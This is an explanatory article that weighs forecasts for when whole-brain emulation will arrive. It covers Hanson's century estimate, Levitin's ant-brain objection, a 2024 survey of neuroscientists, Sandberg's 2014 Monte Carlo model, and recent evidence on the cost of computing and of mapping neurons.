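# When Will Whole-Brain Emulation Arrive? The Century Estimate, the Missing Ant Brain and the Evidence from Sensory Modelling

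## What is being forecast, and how the dispute began

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for scanning a brain in fine detail, building a computer model of the cells and connections that matter, and running the model so that it behaves as the original brain would. Nobody has done this for a human being, and estimates of when somebody will range from a few decades to never. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes an economy in which emulated people ("ems") would be the next great upheaval after farming and industry. He also gave a rough date for the technology's arrival, which soon drew an objection.

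### The exchange of 2016

The neuroscientist Daniel Levitin reviewed the book favorably for the *Wall Street Journal*, and Hanson reprinted parts of the review in *Wall Street Journal on Age of Em*, a post on his blog, Overcoming Bias. Levitin found one weak point. He argued that if human emulation were as near as the predictions required, somebody should already have emulated an ant's brain, a Venus fly trap, or at least some tree bark. Only the ant example bears on brains, because fly traps and bark have no neurons.

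The economist Tyler Cowen was a fairly sympathetic reader of Hanson, but in Marginal Revolution's *Do I think Robin Hanson’s “Age of Em” actually will happen?* (June 2016) he answered that none of this would happen. He wrote that the neuroscientists he knew had never mentioned the prospect, and that the people who predicted it claimed expertise in many neighbouring fields but had not persuaded the specialists. He also saw no sign of it in market prices, even though investors can buy hundred-year bonds.

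Hanson replied in *Tyler Says Never Ems* on Overcoming Bias. He argued that silence among experts proves little, since a phone expert in 1960 would not have brought up mobile phones in casual talk either. He also pointed out that Levitin was himself a neuroscientist and had worried only about timing, and he quoted the sentence about the ants. He had put an estimate of "within roughly a century or so" in the book because readers kept asking, though he thought the book hardly depended on it. He added that even a scenario with a one per cent chance can deserve a book if the future is important enough to have a hundred books written about it.

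Hanson claimed that nearly all neuroscientists, if asked directly, would agree that computer models will eventually capture the key signal processing of brain cells, and would call it a matter of "when, not if". He added in brackets that "we've already done this" for the eyes and ears.

In the post, that remark supports the claim that people can model brain cells at all, whereas Levitin's point about ants concerns how soon they will have modelled enough of those cells. Hanson's only reply to that point was that his book did not depend on the date.

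A commenter below the post, evidently Levitin because he refers to "my review", agreed with "when, not if" and thought most neuroscientists would too. He cited cochlear implants, which send electrical signals to the auditory nerve in place of a damaged inner ear, as a case where something like emulation had already happened for human hearing. He explained that his review had originally said he was "only quibbling about the time scale", but the line was cut for space. He hoped to see the age of em in his lifetime, so that he could learn how it feels for Stephen Stills to play a guitar passage that he himself had been struggling with. Both men therefore accept that emulation is possible but disagree about how soon it will arrive.

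### Emulation and simulation

The standard definitions come from *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a technical report that grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford. In the report, a simulation mimics a system's outward results, while an emulation mimics the internal chain of causes that produces them.

They also gave a formal version. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, and I the input it receives. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and a rule g gives the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t) and its own rules F and G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, allowing for a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

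Taken strictly, the formal version is too demanding, because even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so that a tiny initial error grows until the model diverges from the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the noise already in the brain. The model then follows a course that the brain itself might have taken.

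*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), the most thorough recent survey of the field, still draws this distinction and illustrates it with a large language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might write convincingly in the diarist's style and repeat the diarist's opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent something plausible. An emulation of the diarist's brain would recall the memory or report that there was none. A diary holds far less information than its writer's brain, and many different brains could have produced the same pages, so imitating the diary well does not show how the diarist's brain worked.

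Both definitions require the model to match the brain only at some chosen level of detail. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the bits in its memory but not the currents in its circuits, because the currents affect the result only through the bits. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation, and they accept that emulation is infeasible unless the brain has it at some level between the atom and the whole organ. They list eleven possible levels, from abstract models of thinking down to quantum physics. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants settled on levels four to six, which cover networks of spiking neurons, the electrical state of each cell's membrane, and the concentrations of chemicals inside the cell. Two participants thought that coarser models might be enough, while two others suspected that the first emulations would have to represent protein complexes.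 Much of the disagreement about dates begins with the choice of level, since a deeper level requires more scanning and more computation.

Zanichelli and colleagues add two rules for classifying actual models. The first is that a model counts as "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 per cent of the neurons in the animal's brain. The second sets a baseline, called a "minimal brain emulation", for such things as the accuracy of the wiring, the variety of cell types and the treatment of learning. A model below the baseline is a simulation, however well it performs, and the accuracy of a model above it still has to be measured against a real animal.

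### Neurons, wiring and the three abilities

A neuron is a cell that receives signals and sends out its own, which in many animals are mostly brief electrical pulses called spikes. It passes them to other neurons at junctions called synapses. A connectome is a map of all the neurons in a nervous system and the synapses between them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald et al., 2024) presents one for the brain of the fruit fly, which has on the order of 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses.

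A connectome shows which neurons can influence which, but it leaves out most of what a neuron does with the signals it receives. To represent that, a modeller needs a cell model, a set of equations that calculate a neuron's output from its input. Simple cell models add up the input and fire when the total crosses a threshold. Detailed ones track the opening and closing of the channels through which charged particles cross the cell's membrane. The modeller must also decide how to handle plasticity, the lasting change in synapses or neurons that activity causes. Learning depends on plasticity, so a model with fixed synapses can react to the world but cannot learn from it.

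Zanichelli and colleagues divide the work into three abilities:

- **Recording activity.** Researchers watch neurons at work in a living animal, with electrodes or with molecules that glow when a cell is active. They can also switch chosen neurons on and off with light, to see what each one causes.
- **Mapping structure.** This happens after death. Technicians fix the brain chemically, cut it into slices often just tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people then correct its errors, a stage known as proofreading.
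- **Running an embodied model.** Programmers combine the map and the recordings in a working model and connect it to a simulated or robotic body, so that its output changes what it senses next. They can then compare its activity and its behaviour with the animal's.

In their 2008 list, Sandberg and Bostrom asked for the ability to scan a brain, interpret the scan and simulate the result, with no separate item for recording a living brain. Hanson describes a similar process of scanning the cells, modelling them and waiting for computers to become cheap enough. The later authors list recording separately because modellers need it at two stages. Wiring alone does not determine the strength of a synapse or the excitability of a cell, so modellers need recordings to set those values. They then need further recordings to check the finished model.

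Adding this item makes large brains look harder to emulate. Technicians can spend years imaging a dead brain, but they have to record a living one in action, through tissue, without serious damage. Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording every neuron in a mammal's brain will remain extremely challenging for the foreseeable future. They propose learning how a neuron's structure and molecules predict its behaviour in small animals, where researchers can measure everything, and then applying that knowledge to larger brains. If this works, a human emulation would not need a full recording of a human brain, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

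### How large the brains are

Popular lists often put an ant's neuron count at 250,000, but actual counts are lower. Godfrey and Gronenberg, in *Ant brains*, give a range of roughly 50,000 to 150,000 brain cells, depending on species and body size. They dissolve a brain into a "soup" in which only the cell nuclei stay whole, then count the nuclei in small samples and scale up. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel developed the method for vertebrates in 2005. Godfrey, Swartzlander and Gronenberg (2021), in *Allometric analysis of brain cell number in Hymenoptera suggests ant brains diverge*, applied it to 32 species of ants, bees and wasps and found that ants stand out for their particularly small brains. Gronenberg estimated about 90,000 cells for one desert harvester ant, according to Stolte (2021) in *'Bug Brain Soup' Expands Menu for Scientists Studying Animal Brains*.

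Brain size also varies within a species. Clonal raider ants' bodies are virtually the same size, but Rockefeller University's *A new reference brain could make the clonal raider ant a go-to model species for neuroscience* quotes researchers who could sometimes fit a whole brain into one camera image and sometimes needed four.

A fruit fly has more brain cells than a typical ant, although its body is much smaller. Godfrey and Gronenberg think the main reason is flight, which requires a lot of fast visual processing. Visual centres make up almost half of a fly's brain but only about 2 per cent of a typical ant worker's. Anyone who can emulate a fly should therefore be able to emulate an ant, if cell count is the only measure.

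Published counts of the neurons in a fly's brain differ widely. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* reports 139,255 in the completed FlyWire connectome, while *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021) reports 199,380, using the soup method. Sex does not explain the gap, since Raji and Potter found no significant difference between males and females. They also found that the parts of a fly's brain added up to about 5 per cent more cells than the whole, but this inconsistency is too small to explain the gap. The connectome figure seems safer because it comes from counting individually traced cells. But if the higher figure were right, the connectome would hold only 70 per cent of the fly's neurons, and a model built on all of it would miss the 90 per cent threshold for a whole brain.

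| Animal | Neurons | Human brain is larger by a factor of | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | 300, in the whole body | about 290 million | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Ant | about 50,000–150,000 brain cells, by species | about 570,000 to 1.7 million | Godfrey and Gronenberg |
| Larval zebrafish | about 100,000 | about 860,000 | Round figure in general use |
| Fruit fly | 139,255 traced; 199,380 by nucleus count | about 430,000 to 620,000 | *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*; Raji and Potter |
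| Mouse | about 71 million by nucleus count; 100 million as a round figure | about 860 to 1,200 | Herculano-Houzel's method; round figure from Zanichelli and colleagues |
| Human | about 86 billion | 1 | Herculano-Houzel's method; Godfrey and Gronenberg give roughly 90 billion |

The ant figures include some cells that are not neurons. Raji and Potter found that about nine in ten brain cells in flies and mosquitoes are neurons, so the correction is small if ants are similar.

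### What an arrival date can mean

Two people who both say "2100" may be forecasting different events. Sandberg and Bostrom describe several levels of success. The lower levels include a complete scan and a database of the brain's parts, which they do not count as emulation. The next level is a model that produces basic activity typical of the species, such as a state of deep sleep. A generic emulation, one level higher, has the full range of human behaviour and learning but no particular person's memories. The level above that is an individual emulation, which resembles one person's brain more than anyone else's and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. A still higher level is an emulation that could hold a normal human job. Hanson's economy needs at least this last kind, while a generic emulation of an ant could answer Levitin's complaint.

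The price of an emulation matters as much as its kind. A first emulation might cost billions and run far more slowly than the brain it copies, and the 2008 definition explicitly allows for a difference in speed. An economic upheaval would require cheap emulations. Hanson works out how much computing an emulated brain requires, then asks when that much computing will be affordable. Reason's *Billions of Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* likewise includes computers and brain scanners that are both fast and cheap in its summary of his requirements. Cheap emulations need not come long after the first one. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he said that the em revolution "won't happen soon" but that, when it does appear, it could happen within five years.

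Sandberg and Bostrom sought to estimate another kind of date, the earliest point at which there would be enough resources to produce an emulation at a given level of detail and price. This date is a lower bound, because scanners and computers might be ready before the cell models, which would delay emulation.

A forecast also carries a probability, even if the forecaster doesn't mention one. A median estimate is the year by which arrival is as likely as not. A range gives an early and a late date, with a stated chance that the true date lies between them. Hanson's forecast of "within roughly a century or so" is neither a median nor a range. Counted from 2016, it points to about 2116. "Within" suggests that this is the latest date and that arrival could come well before it, but "roughly" and "or so" make the date approximate. Because Hanson attached no probability to the forecast, treating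 2116 as his median would be a guess.

Some dates also assume that no other technology overtakes emulation first. Sandberg and Bostrom had already named artificial intelligence as one that might. A reader who commented on Hanson's reply expected modelling to succeed but doubted the scanning, and predicted that training artificial neural networks would be a cheaper way to obtain useful skills than copying a person who has them. A forecaster can therefore believe that human emulation will be feasible by 2116 and still expect that nobody will have paid for it by then.

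## The case for about a century

Hanson's argument starts from a common task in computing, which is moving a program that runs only on an old machine to a new one. Programmers could study the program, guess how it works and write a new version, or they could write an emulator, which makes the new machine behave like the old one, and copy the program across without understanding it. Hanson proposes the second approach for the human brain. If he is right, the date of emulation depends on how fast certain tools improve, and nobody has to explain the mind first.

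### Three technologies

In his talk *The Age of Em*, which has the same title as his book, Hanson said that emulation needs three technologies. The first is plenty of cheap, fast computers working in parallel. The second is scanners that can record a particular brain in enough spatial and chemical detail to show each cell's type and connections. The third is a model of every kind of brain cell. With a good enough scan and a full set of cell models, engineers could assemble a model that responds to input as the original brain would. Hanson said that none of the three technologies was good enough yet, but that all plausibly would be within about a century.

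In *When Simulations Replace Reality*, an interview for *Scientific American*'s former blog network, Horgan asked Hanson why engineers should be able to emulate brains that scientists cannot explain. Hanson replied that explanation is a matter of degree. People partly understand muscle, bone and blood, and they know a great deal about the eyes, ears, hands and mouths that exchange signals with the brain. They have built working replacements for many of these parts. An em would replace the brain's signal processing in the same way. To build one, engineers need only know how each type of cell processes signals, not why billions of these cells together produce a memory or a decision.

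This step makes a century believable because it replaces an open-ended scientific problem with a long but finite list of cell types. But it works only if everything that matters happens at the level of cells and their connections, and if a scan reveals enough about each cell for engineers to choose the right model and set its values. The comparison with emulating old computers is weakest here, because a programmer can usually consult the manual for an old machine's processor, while neuroscientists would first have to work out how each type of neuron behaves.

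### Where the hundred years comes from

In the talk, Hanson said the date depends on how deep into the brain's structure the models have to go. Deeper models take longer to develop and need more computing, which takes longer to become cheap. He thought "even in the worst case" the wait would be roughly a century.

His reply to Cowen on Overcoming Bias describes how one could use depth to estimate a date. Modellers would estimate the number of bits, b, needed to store the state of an inactive brain cell and the number of processing steps per second, s, needed to mimic an active one. A brain of N cells would then need roughly N × b bits of memory and at most N × s steps per second. Forecasters of computing costs could say when that much hardware will be affordable, and economists could work out the consequences.

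This method gives a date only for the computers. Hanson put no figures on b or s in the reply, the talk or the interview, and he offered no similar method for the scanners or the cell models. Emulation has to wait for whichever of the three comes last. If each had an independent 80 per cent chance of being ready within a century, the chance that all three would be ready is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The real figure would be higher because the chances are linked, as better computers also help with scanning and modelling, but a forecaster can still be confident about each technology and much less confident about emulation.

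Hanson also uses the history of economic growth as a reason to expect some great change within a century. In the talk he estimates that the human economy doubled about every quarter of a million years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. If the pattern continues, another jump should come within the next century or so, after which the economy would double roughly every month. He offers emulation as one plausible cause. But the pattern rests on only two earlier jumps and would fit any sufficiently disruptive technology, so it adds little to the case for emulation.

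### The assumption about other AI

In another post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that the estimate of a century "isn't central" to the book. He cared about the order of events. Even if ems took many centuries, he expected them to arrive before anybody built human-level AI by the usual methods, meaning programs that people write or train without copying a brain.

He based that expectation on conversations with AI researchers who had spent at least twenty years in the field. He asked them what share of the distance to human-level ability AI had covered in those twenty years. They typically said 5 to 10 per cent, with no noticeable acceleration. At those rates, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He gave a similar estimate of at least a century and perhaps several in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

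Critics attacked this part of the book early. Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016) called slow progress in other AI one of the book's most important assumptions. It also reported the blogger Scott Alexander's complaint that Hanson had rejected survey data gathered by validated techniques in favor of informal surveys.

The assumption now looks wrong, and a reader who commented below Hanson's post thought it "past time to declare that this post has aged badly". At the rate Hanson's researchers described, AI should have moved only another 2.5 to 5 per cent of the way to human level in the ten years after 2016. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quotes the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that nobody will ever again need him to prove a theorem. Aaronson thinks that the Singularity, a runaway transformation driven by AI, has already started, though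 very unevenly, since he still unloads his own dishwasher. If AI can take over a leading researcher's main work, it is unlikely to be centuries from human level.

The estimate for emulation doesn't depend on that assumption. Faster progress in language models doesn't make brains harder to scan or neurons harder to model. But it casts doubt on Hanson's claim that ems will cause the next great upheaval. He had argued that ems would have time for an era of their own even if other AI followed them. At its present pace, the economy would double about twenty times in three centuries. If ems arrived halfway through those doublings, ten would remain, and an economy that doubled monthly would complete them in ten months. Ems running much faster than human brains could experience those months as ten centuries or more. If human-level AI arrives first, that era may never happen, even if the scanners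 and cell models are ready on Hanson's schedule.

### Hanson's later statements

In his book, Hanson gave at least a 5 per cent chance that his analysis would usefully describe the future. He at first became more confident, and Overcoming Bias' *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later post, raises the figure to 80 per cent. He reasoned that ems would run on the same hardware as other software and could therefore compete with it for many kinds of work, perhaps for a long time. But the 80 per cent applies to a period that begins once ems are as cheap as ordinary workers, and it does not estimate when that will be.

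In the early 2020s, a magazine asked several commentators for the year by which they were 50 per cent confident that a machine would match most humans in every intellectual domain. In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, Hanson answered roughly 2150. He was "pretty sure" that it would not happen within thirty years and offered to bet on it. He recalled that impressive demonstrations had persuaded him in 1983 to leave graduate school in physics for AI research, and that similar demonstrations had appeared in every decade since 1950. He also guessed that emulation was "a bit more likely" than AI based on language models to reach human level first.

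Hanson counts an emulated person as a human-level machine. If he thought there was only an even chance of any such machine by 2150, his median estimate for emulation must have been 2150 or later. It was probably a good deal later, since he gave emulation only a slight edge over its rival. Even 2150 is 34 years after 2116, the date that the book's "within roughly a century or so" suggests, so either he had become more pessimistic or the phrase never meant even odds.

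By 2026 he had moved further in that direction. In Info-Tech's interview *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he said that he had come to "fear and maybe even expect" that the future in his book would be "put off for longer than I had hoped". His reason is falling birth rates rather than anything about brains. He expects a smaller population and economy to produce fewer innovations. He thinks that the present civilization may decline and give way to groups that are now small, insular and fast-growing, such as the Amish, and that several cycles of rise and fall might pass before somebody finds a remedy. The topics of his earlier episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution included an innovation pause of several centuries.

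In the same interview Hanson still saw a "substantial chance" that ems would be the first human-level AI. He said that excitement about AI has surged roughly every thirty years for over a century, and he bet that the current boom would not be the last. He expected this boom to affect software most, where spending might triple, and thought that another boom thirty years from now might produce machines that can fully replace people. He had earlier spoken of that taking centuries. If other AI could arrive within decades while a shrinking economy delays ems, the chance that ems come first should have fallen a lot.

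### A survey of neuroscientists

The best independent support for a century comes from a survey of 312 neuroscientists, which Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie conducted between August and October 2024 and reported in *What are memories made of?* (*PLOS One*, 2025). Most of the questions were about the physical basis of long-term memory, but one section was about when emulation would arrive.

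The survey went to two groups. The first was researchers who had published on engrams, the physical traces that memories leave in the brain. Of the 273 reached by email and offered $75 for a completed survey, 33 responded (12.1 per cent). The second was people listed with an abstract in the 2022–2024 programmes of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. Of the 3,830 reached by email and offered $20, 279 responded (7.3 per cent). Only 230 of the 312 respondents finished the survey, and the questions about emulation came near the end, so probably fewer than 312 people answered them.

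Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues defined a whole-brain emulation as a digital version of a brain that copies its internal causal structure so closely that nobody could distinguish its behaviour from the original's. They asked when the first worm (*C. elegans*), mouse and human would be emulated. For each species, respondents gave the years by which they were 10, 50 and 90 per cent confident this would have happened, rounded to the nearest option on a list: every tenth year from 2025 to 2095, then 2125, 2150, 2200 and "Never". The median answers were as follows.

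| Species | 10 per cent confident by | 50 per cent confident by | 90 per cent confident by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 2035 | 2045 | 2055 |
| Mouse | 2045 | 2065 | 2095 |
| Human | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 |

The median year for a human emulation, 2125, is close to Hanson's 2116, but the forecasts mean different things. Hanson said "within" a century, whereas the median respondent thought an emulation was as likely as not to take longer than that. The survey date is also for the first emulation at any price, while Hanson's economy depends on cheap ones. The medians for different levels of confidence may come from different respondents, so together they may not match any one person's forecast.

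The answers also fit Hanson's claim that neuroscientists would call good computer models of brain cells a matter of "when, not if". Respondents judged something harder, the emulation of a whole brain, and only 10.3 per cent gave human emulation less than a 10 per cent chance of ever happening. The median date for 90 per cent confidence was 2200, so at least half were 90 per cent confident that it would happen by about then. Anyone who expects a human emulation must also expect adequate cell models. But the survey had no separate question about cell models, so it cannot show that nearly all neuroscientists accept Hanson's claim.

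The respondents were less clear about how much detail is required, which Hanson says decides the date. Most (70.5 per cent) agreed that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in connections and their strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. Yet a majority also said that, to extract a memory, a scan would have to capture the types and locations of at least some individual biomolecules. If they are right, a scan of the wiring alone will not be enough, and Hanson's scanners will need considerable chemical resolution.

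### How far to trust the survey

More than nine in ten of the COSYNE researchers invited did not respond. If people who take emulation seriously were more willing to take part, the medians would be too early. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues reply that the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so nobody could have signed up because of an interest in emulation. The payments probably also attracted some people with no strong views. But about a quarter of those who started didn't finish, and sceptics may have left when the questions became strange. The team found no significant differences in age, education, publications or research approach between people who finished and people who stopped after the opening questions about themselves. These similarities are reassuring, but they don't show what the dropouts thought about emulation.

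The dates on the menu are widely spaced around the human forecast. Someone who rounded correctly would have chosen 2125 for any date from about 2110 to 2137, so the median could be more than a decade off in either direction. Someone who expected emulation in 2400 had to choose between 2200 and "Never", so the respondents' true 90 per cent date could be well beyond 2200. Respondents may also have favoured 2125 because it was a round number of years away, almost exactly a hundred.

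The researchers who ran the survey have an interest in the subject. Kendziorra works at the European Biostasis Foundation, which promotes preserving people after death in the hope of reviving them later. Before the questions on emulation, respondents read about a method of preserving brains and estimated how likely memories were to survive it. They were told to assume perfect preservation, which could have made emulation seem easier. However, the full questionnaire is public, and not all the results favour preservation. The median respondent gave only a 41 per cent chance that a preserved brain would retain enough information to decode any long-term memories. An advocate of preservation also has no obvious reason to favour a particular date, because a preserved brain can be stored until emulation is possible.

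I think the most serious weakness is one that no recruitment method could fix.

Neuroscientists rarely forecast technology decades ahead, and nobody can check a forecast about 2125 in time to learn from it. Hanson himself wrote that people shouldn't expect typical neuroscientists to have good estimates of future computing costs. Some of the answers also seem inconsistent. Respondents gave a median 62 per cent chance that an emulation built from a complete structural map of an animal's brain and detailed electrical recordings of its cells could, even in theory, reproduce the animal's long-term memory. That is hard to reconcile with 90 per cent confidence in a human emulation by 2200. Some respondents may have had richer data or a looser definition of emulation in mind, and some commented that the term was ambiguous.

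In the survey's defence, many COSYNE researchers build computer models of neurons, so they are better placed than most neuroscientists to judge at least one of Hanson's three technologies. Using the median also limits the influence of extreme guesses. Part of the forecast can be checked fairly soon, because the median respondent was 90 per cent confident that somebody would emulate a worm by 2055. If that date passes without a worm emulation, the forecast for human emulation will look too early as well.

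## The case for a few decades

Emulation can't arrive until the last of Hanson's three technologies does. In 2014 Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the 2008 report on emulation, tried to calculate when that would be, with encouragement from Hanson and others. His estimate was about 2064, roughly half a century before the date in Hanson's book.

### Sandberg's 2014 model

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, had a computer draw a random value for each quantity that nobody knows, work out when emulation would arrive, and repeat this 100,000 times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the date is if the assumptions are right. Each run had six steps:

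1. The program draws the level of detail that an emulation needs. On average this is a detailed electrical model of each neuron, in line with the consensus of the 2007 workshop, and the draws typically vary by one level on the 2008 list.
2. It turns that level into a computing requirement, C, by estimating how many neurons, synapses or molecules the emulation must track and how much work each one takes.
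3. It draws a computing budget, B, between $1 million and $1 billion.
4. It draws a curve, M(t), for the computing power that one dollar buys in year t. The curve follows past data and eventually flattens, because physics limits how far computers can improve. Hardware is ready in the first year when M(t) × B reaches C.
5. It draws a year, within 30 years of 2014, when serious work on scanning whole brains begins. It then adds a delay of about ten years, with a standard deviation of ten, before the work succeeds. Sandberg based the ten years on projects like the sequencing of the human genome.
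6. It draws another delay, from the same starting year, for the neuroscience that turns a scan into a running model. This one is much more uncertain, with a standard deviation of 30 years.

Emulation arrives when all three are ready, so T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience).

Half of the successful runs ended by 2064, and only 2.4 per cent ended before 2040. Computing power was the last requirement to be met in 56 per cent of runs, neuroscience in 35 per cent and scanning in 8 per cent.

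Which technology arrives last matters almost as much as the date. If computing comes last, researchers will already have working emulations of small animals, and everybody will see the human one coming. In the runs where this happened, a million dollars bought at most one emulation, and sometimes only a thousandth of one. If neuroscience comes last, the field may seem stuck for decades until a breakthrough, by which time computers could run many human emulations at once. Hanson's cheap ems would then follow almost immediately.

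Sandberg also tried other data and another curve for the cost of computing.

| Version | Median arrival | Middle half of runs | Last piece to arrive | Runs that fail for lack of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main version | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Computing 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% | 20% |
| Older data on computing costs | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Computing 32%, neuroscience 51%, scanning 17% | 51% |
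| Steady exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually computing | None |

The medians leave out the failed runs. Counting them in the main version would move the year by which emulation has a 50% chance of arriving to somewhere between 2064 and 2080. With the older data, more than half the runs fail, so the chance never reaches 50%. Sandberg warns against treating the failure rates as serious probabilities, because they follow from guesses about how much detail an emulation needs.

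Steady exponential growth gives the latest date, even though it has no ceiling, because the curve follows the slow long-run trend and misses the faster growth after 2000. With every other assumption in the model unchanged, switching to this curve moves the median by 51 years, to within a year of Hanson's 2116, although Sandberg writes that other data and curves "do not change the conclusions drastically".

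The delay for neuroscience is also a guess. Sandberg doubts that anybody can make a much better one, because researchers won't know which past projects this one resembles until they are well into it. The model also assumes that the problem has a solution.

### Computing since 2014

The most common bottleneck in Sandberg's runs has eased considerably. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the computing load for two versions of a human brain model. The simpler one treats each neuron as a single point. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, tracks its ion channels, and lets synapses strengthen or weaken briefly with use. Even the second version would fit on a machine comparable to Colossus, xAI's cluster of 100,000 AI chips.

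Max Schons, who led the work on that report, discussed a version that needs less computing power in his 2026 essay *Building Brains on a Computer*. He wrote that a mouse brain made of the simplest possible neurons would need about 20 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that run most AI), and a human brain about 20,000.

Moving data is harder than doing the arithmetic. A simulated neuron sends signals to thousands of others, many of them on different chips, and the chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Over the past two decades, peak arithmetic speed has grown 3-fold every two years, while the speed of reading memory has grown only 1.6-fold and the speed of links between chips 1.4-fold over the same interval. In the largest attempt so far, Lu and colleagues at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 GPUs. Their model ran between 65 and 119 times slower than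 a living brain. They had to estimate the wiring from scans far too coarse to show single cells, so the simulation tested the computers but did not emulate a particular person's brain.

Event-driven software could reduce the arithmetic in a simulation by a couple of orders of magnitude. Most programs update every neuron and synapse about 10,000 times per simulated second, whether or not anything has happened, whereas an event-driven program updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. This approach works less well for detailed neurons, whose state changes continuously, and for dense networks that fire often.

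This evidence doesn't establish how much computing a human emulation needs. Zanichelli and colleagues' two versions both leave out long-term plasticity, so neither could form a new lasting memory. The 2008 report's estimates ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second, depending on the level of detail, and Colossus has a theoretical peak of about 10^20. Computing is still a severe obstacle if an emulation has to track individual proteins, and Sandberg thought emulation would probably never be feasible if it needed much more detail than that.

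At the levels of detail most modellers favour, though, computing power no longer looks like the last requirement to be met. A short summary of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025) names experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. Removing the hardware delay from Sandberg's model would make its median date earlier. That date would then depend on his guesses about scanning and neuroscience, and his scanning guess already looks too optimistic.

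### The price of a wiring diagram

Large-scale scanning began within Sandberg's 30 years. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health launched a $150 million programme to develop tools for mapping connections across whole brains. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics at the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology* describes a 2024 grant that supports work towards complete maps of vertebrate and mammalian brains.

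If 2023 counts as the start, Sandberg's average delay would put a successful human scan at about 2033. The American programme's goal is to have the infrastructure for a complete map of a mouse brain by that year. Its nearer goal is to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028. Changes in funding priorities seem to have disrupted one of its largest projects in 2025. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse's, according to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024). The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail is about one cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole. Sandberg's model also put no limit on the cost of scanning, which now seems likely to cost more than the computers.

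Optimists point to how fast the cost of mapping a neuron has fallen. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome, which researchers traced by hand and published in 1986, cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. But these neurons are small, and Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 for a rodent neuron, which is bigger and has many more branches. To map a whole brain for $1 billion, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and one cent for a human.

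The historical trend is too slow to deliver human emulation in a few decades. The cost of mapping a neuron fell from $16,500 to $100 in about 39 years, halving roughly every five years. At that rate, a cost of $1,000 would fall to $10 around 2060 and to one cent in the 2110s. Mapping a human connectome for $100 billion would require a cost of about $1 per neuron, which the trend would reach near 2080. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* instead shows the cost heading towards $1 by 2030, a hundredfold drop in about five years. Anyone who expects human emulation by mid-century assumes that recent methods have broken the old trend.

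Most of the bet concerns proofreading. Schons cites a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, which estimated that a mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Twenty electron microscopes would run for about five years, proofreading would take around 100,000 person-years, and the whole project would last up to 17 years. E11 Bio (2024), a non-profit developing another way to trace neurons, adds about $800 million for aligning the images and tracing the cells. It says proofreading makes up more than 95 per cent of the total, although its own figures give about 86 per cent at the low end.

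Other estimates differ widely. Zanichelli and colleagues say only that proofreading a mouse brain could cost "upwards of $1 billion", while Schons's figure of $1,000 per neuron implies $70 billion for 70 million neurons. The higher figure is probably misleading, because it comes from some of the hardest cells to trace. Checking the local branches of one large cortical neuron takes about 40 hours, but some 52 million of a mouse's neurons are in the cerebellum, where most cells are tiny. The Wellcome range works out at $100–300 per neuron, which is a more plausible average.

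Schons called emulation "absurd" when he first saw those figures in 2023. He changed his mind because of three developments:

- **Expansion microscopy.** Technicians soak brain tissue in a gel that swells, enlarging it up to about twenty times, so that ordinary light microscopes can show details that once required an electron microscope. They can also stain particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly cannot show.
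- **Protein barcodes.** E11 Bio gives neurons different combinations of proteins, which act as colour codes. Software can then match two pieces of the same neuron even if there is a gap between them. In a test on mouse tissue, the codes made automatic tracing eight times as accurate as a single colour did.
- **PATHFINDER.** This AI system from Google proposes ways to join fragments of neurons and rejects those that produce an unlikely shape. On high-quality images, it made proofreading 84 times faster.

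With these methods, Schons thinks a mouse connectome could take about five years and cost $100 million, although elsewhere in the essay he puts the first one in the "low hundreds of millions". Nobody has used any of these methods on a whole mammalian brain. Getting barcodes into nearly every neuron remains unsolved, since the best injections into the bloodstream reach only 5 to 20 per cent of brain cells.

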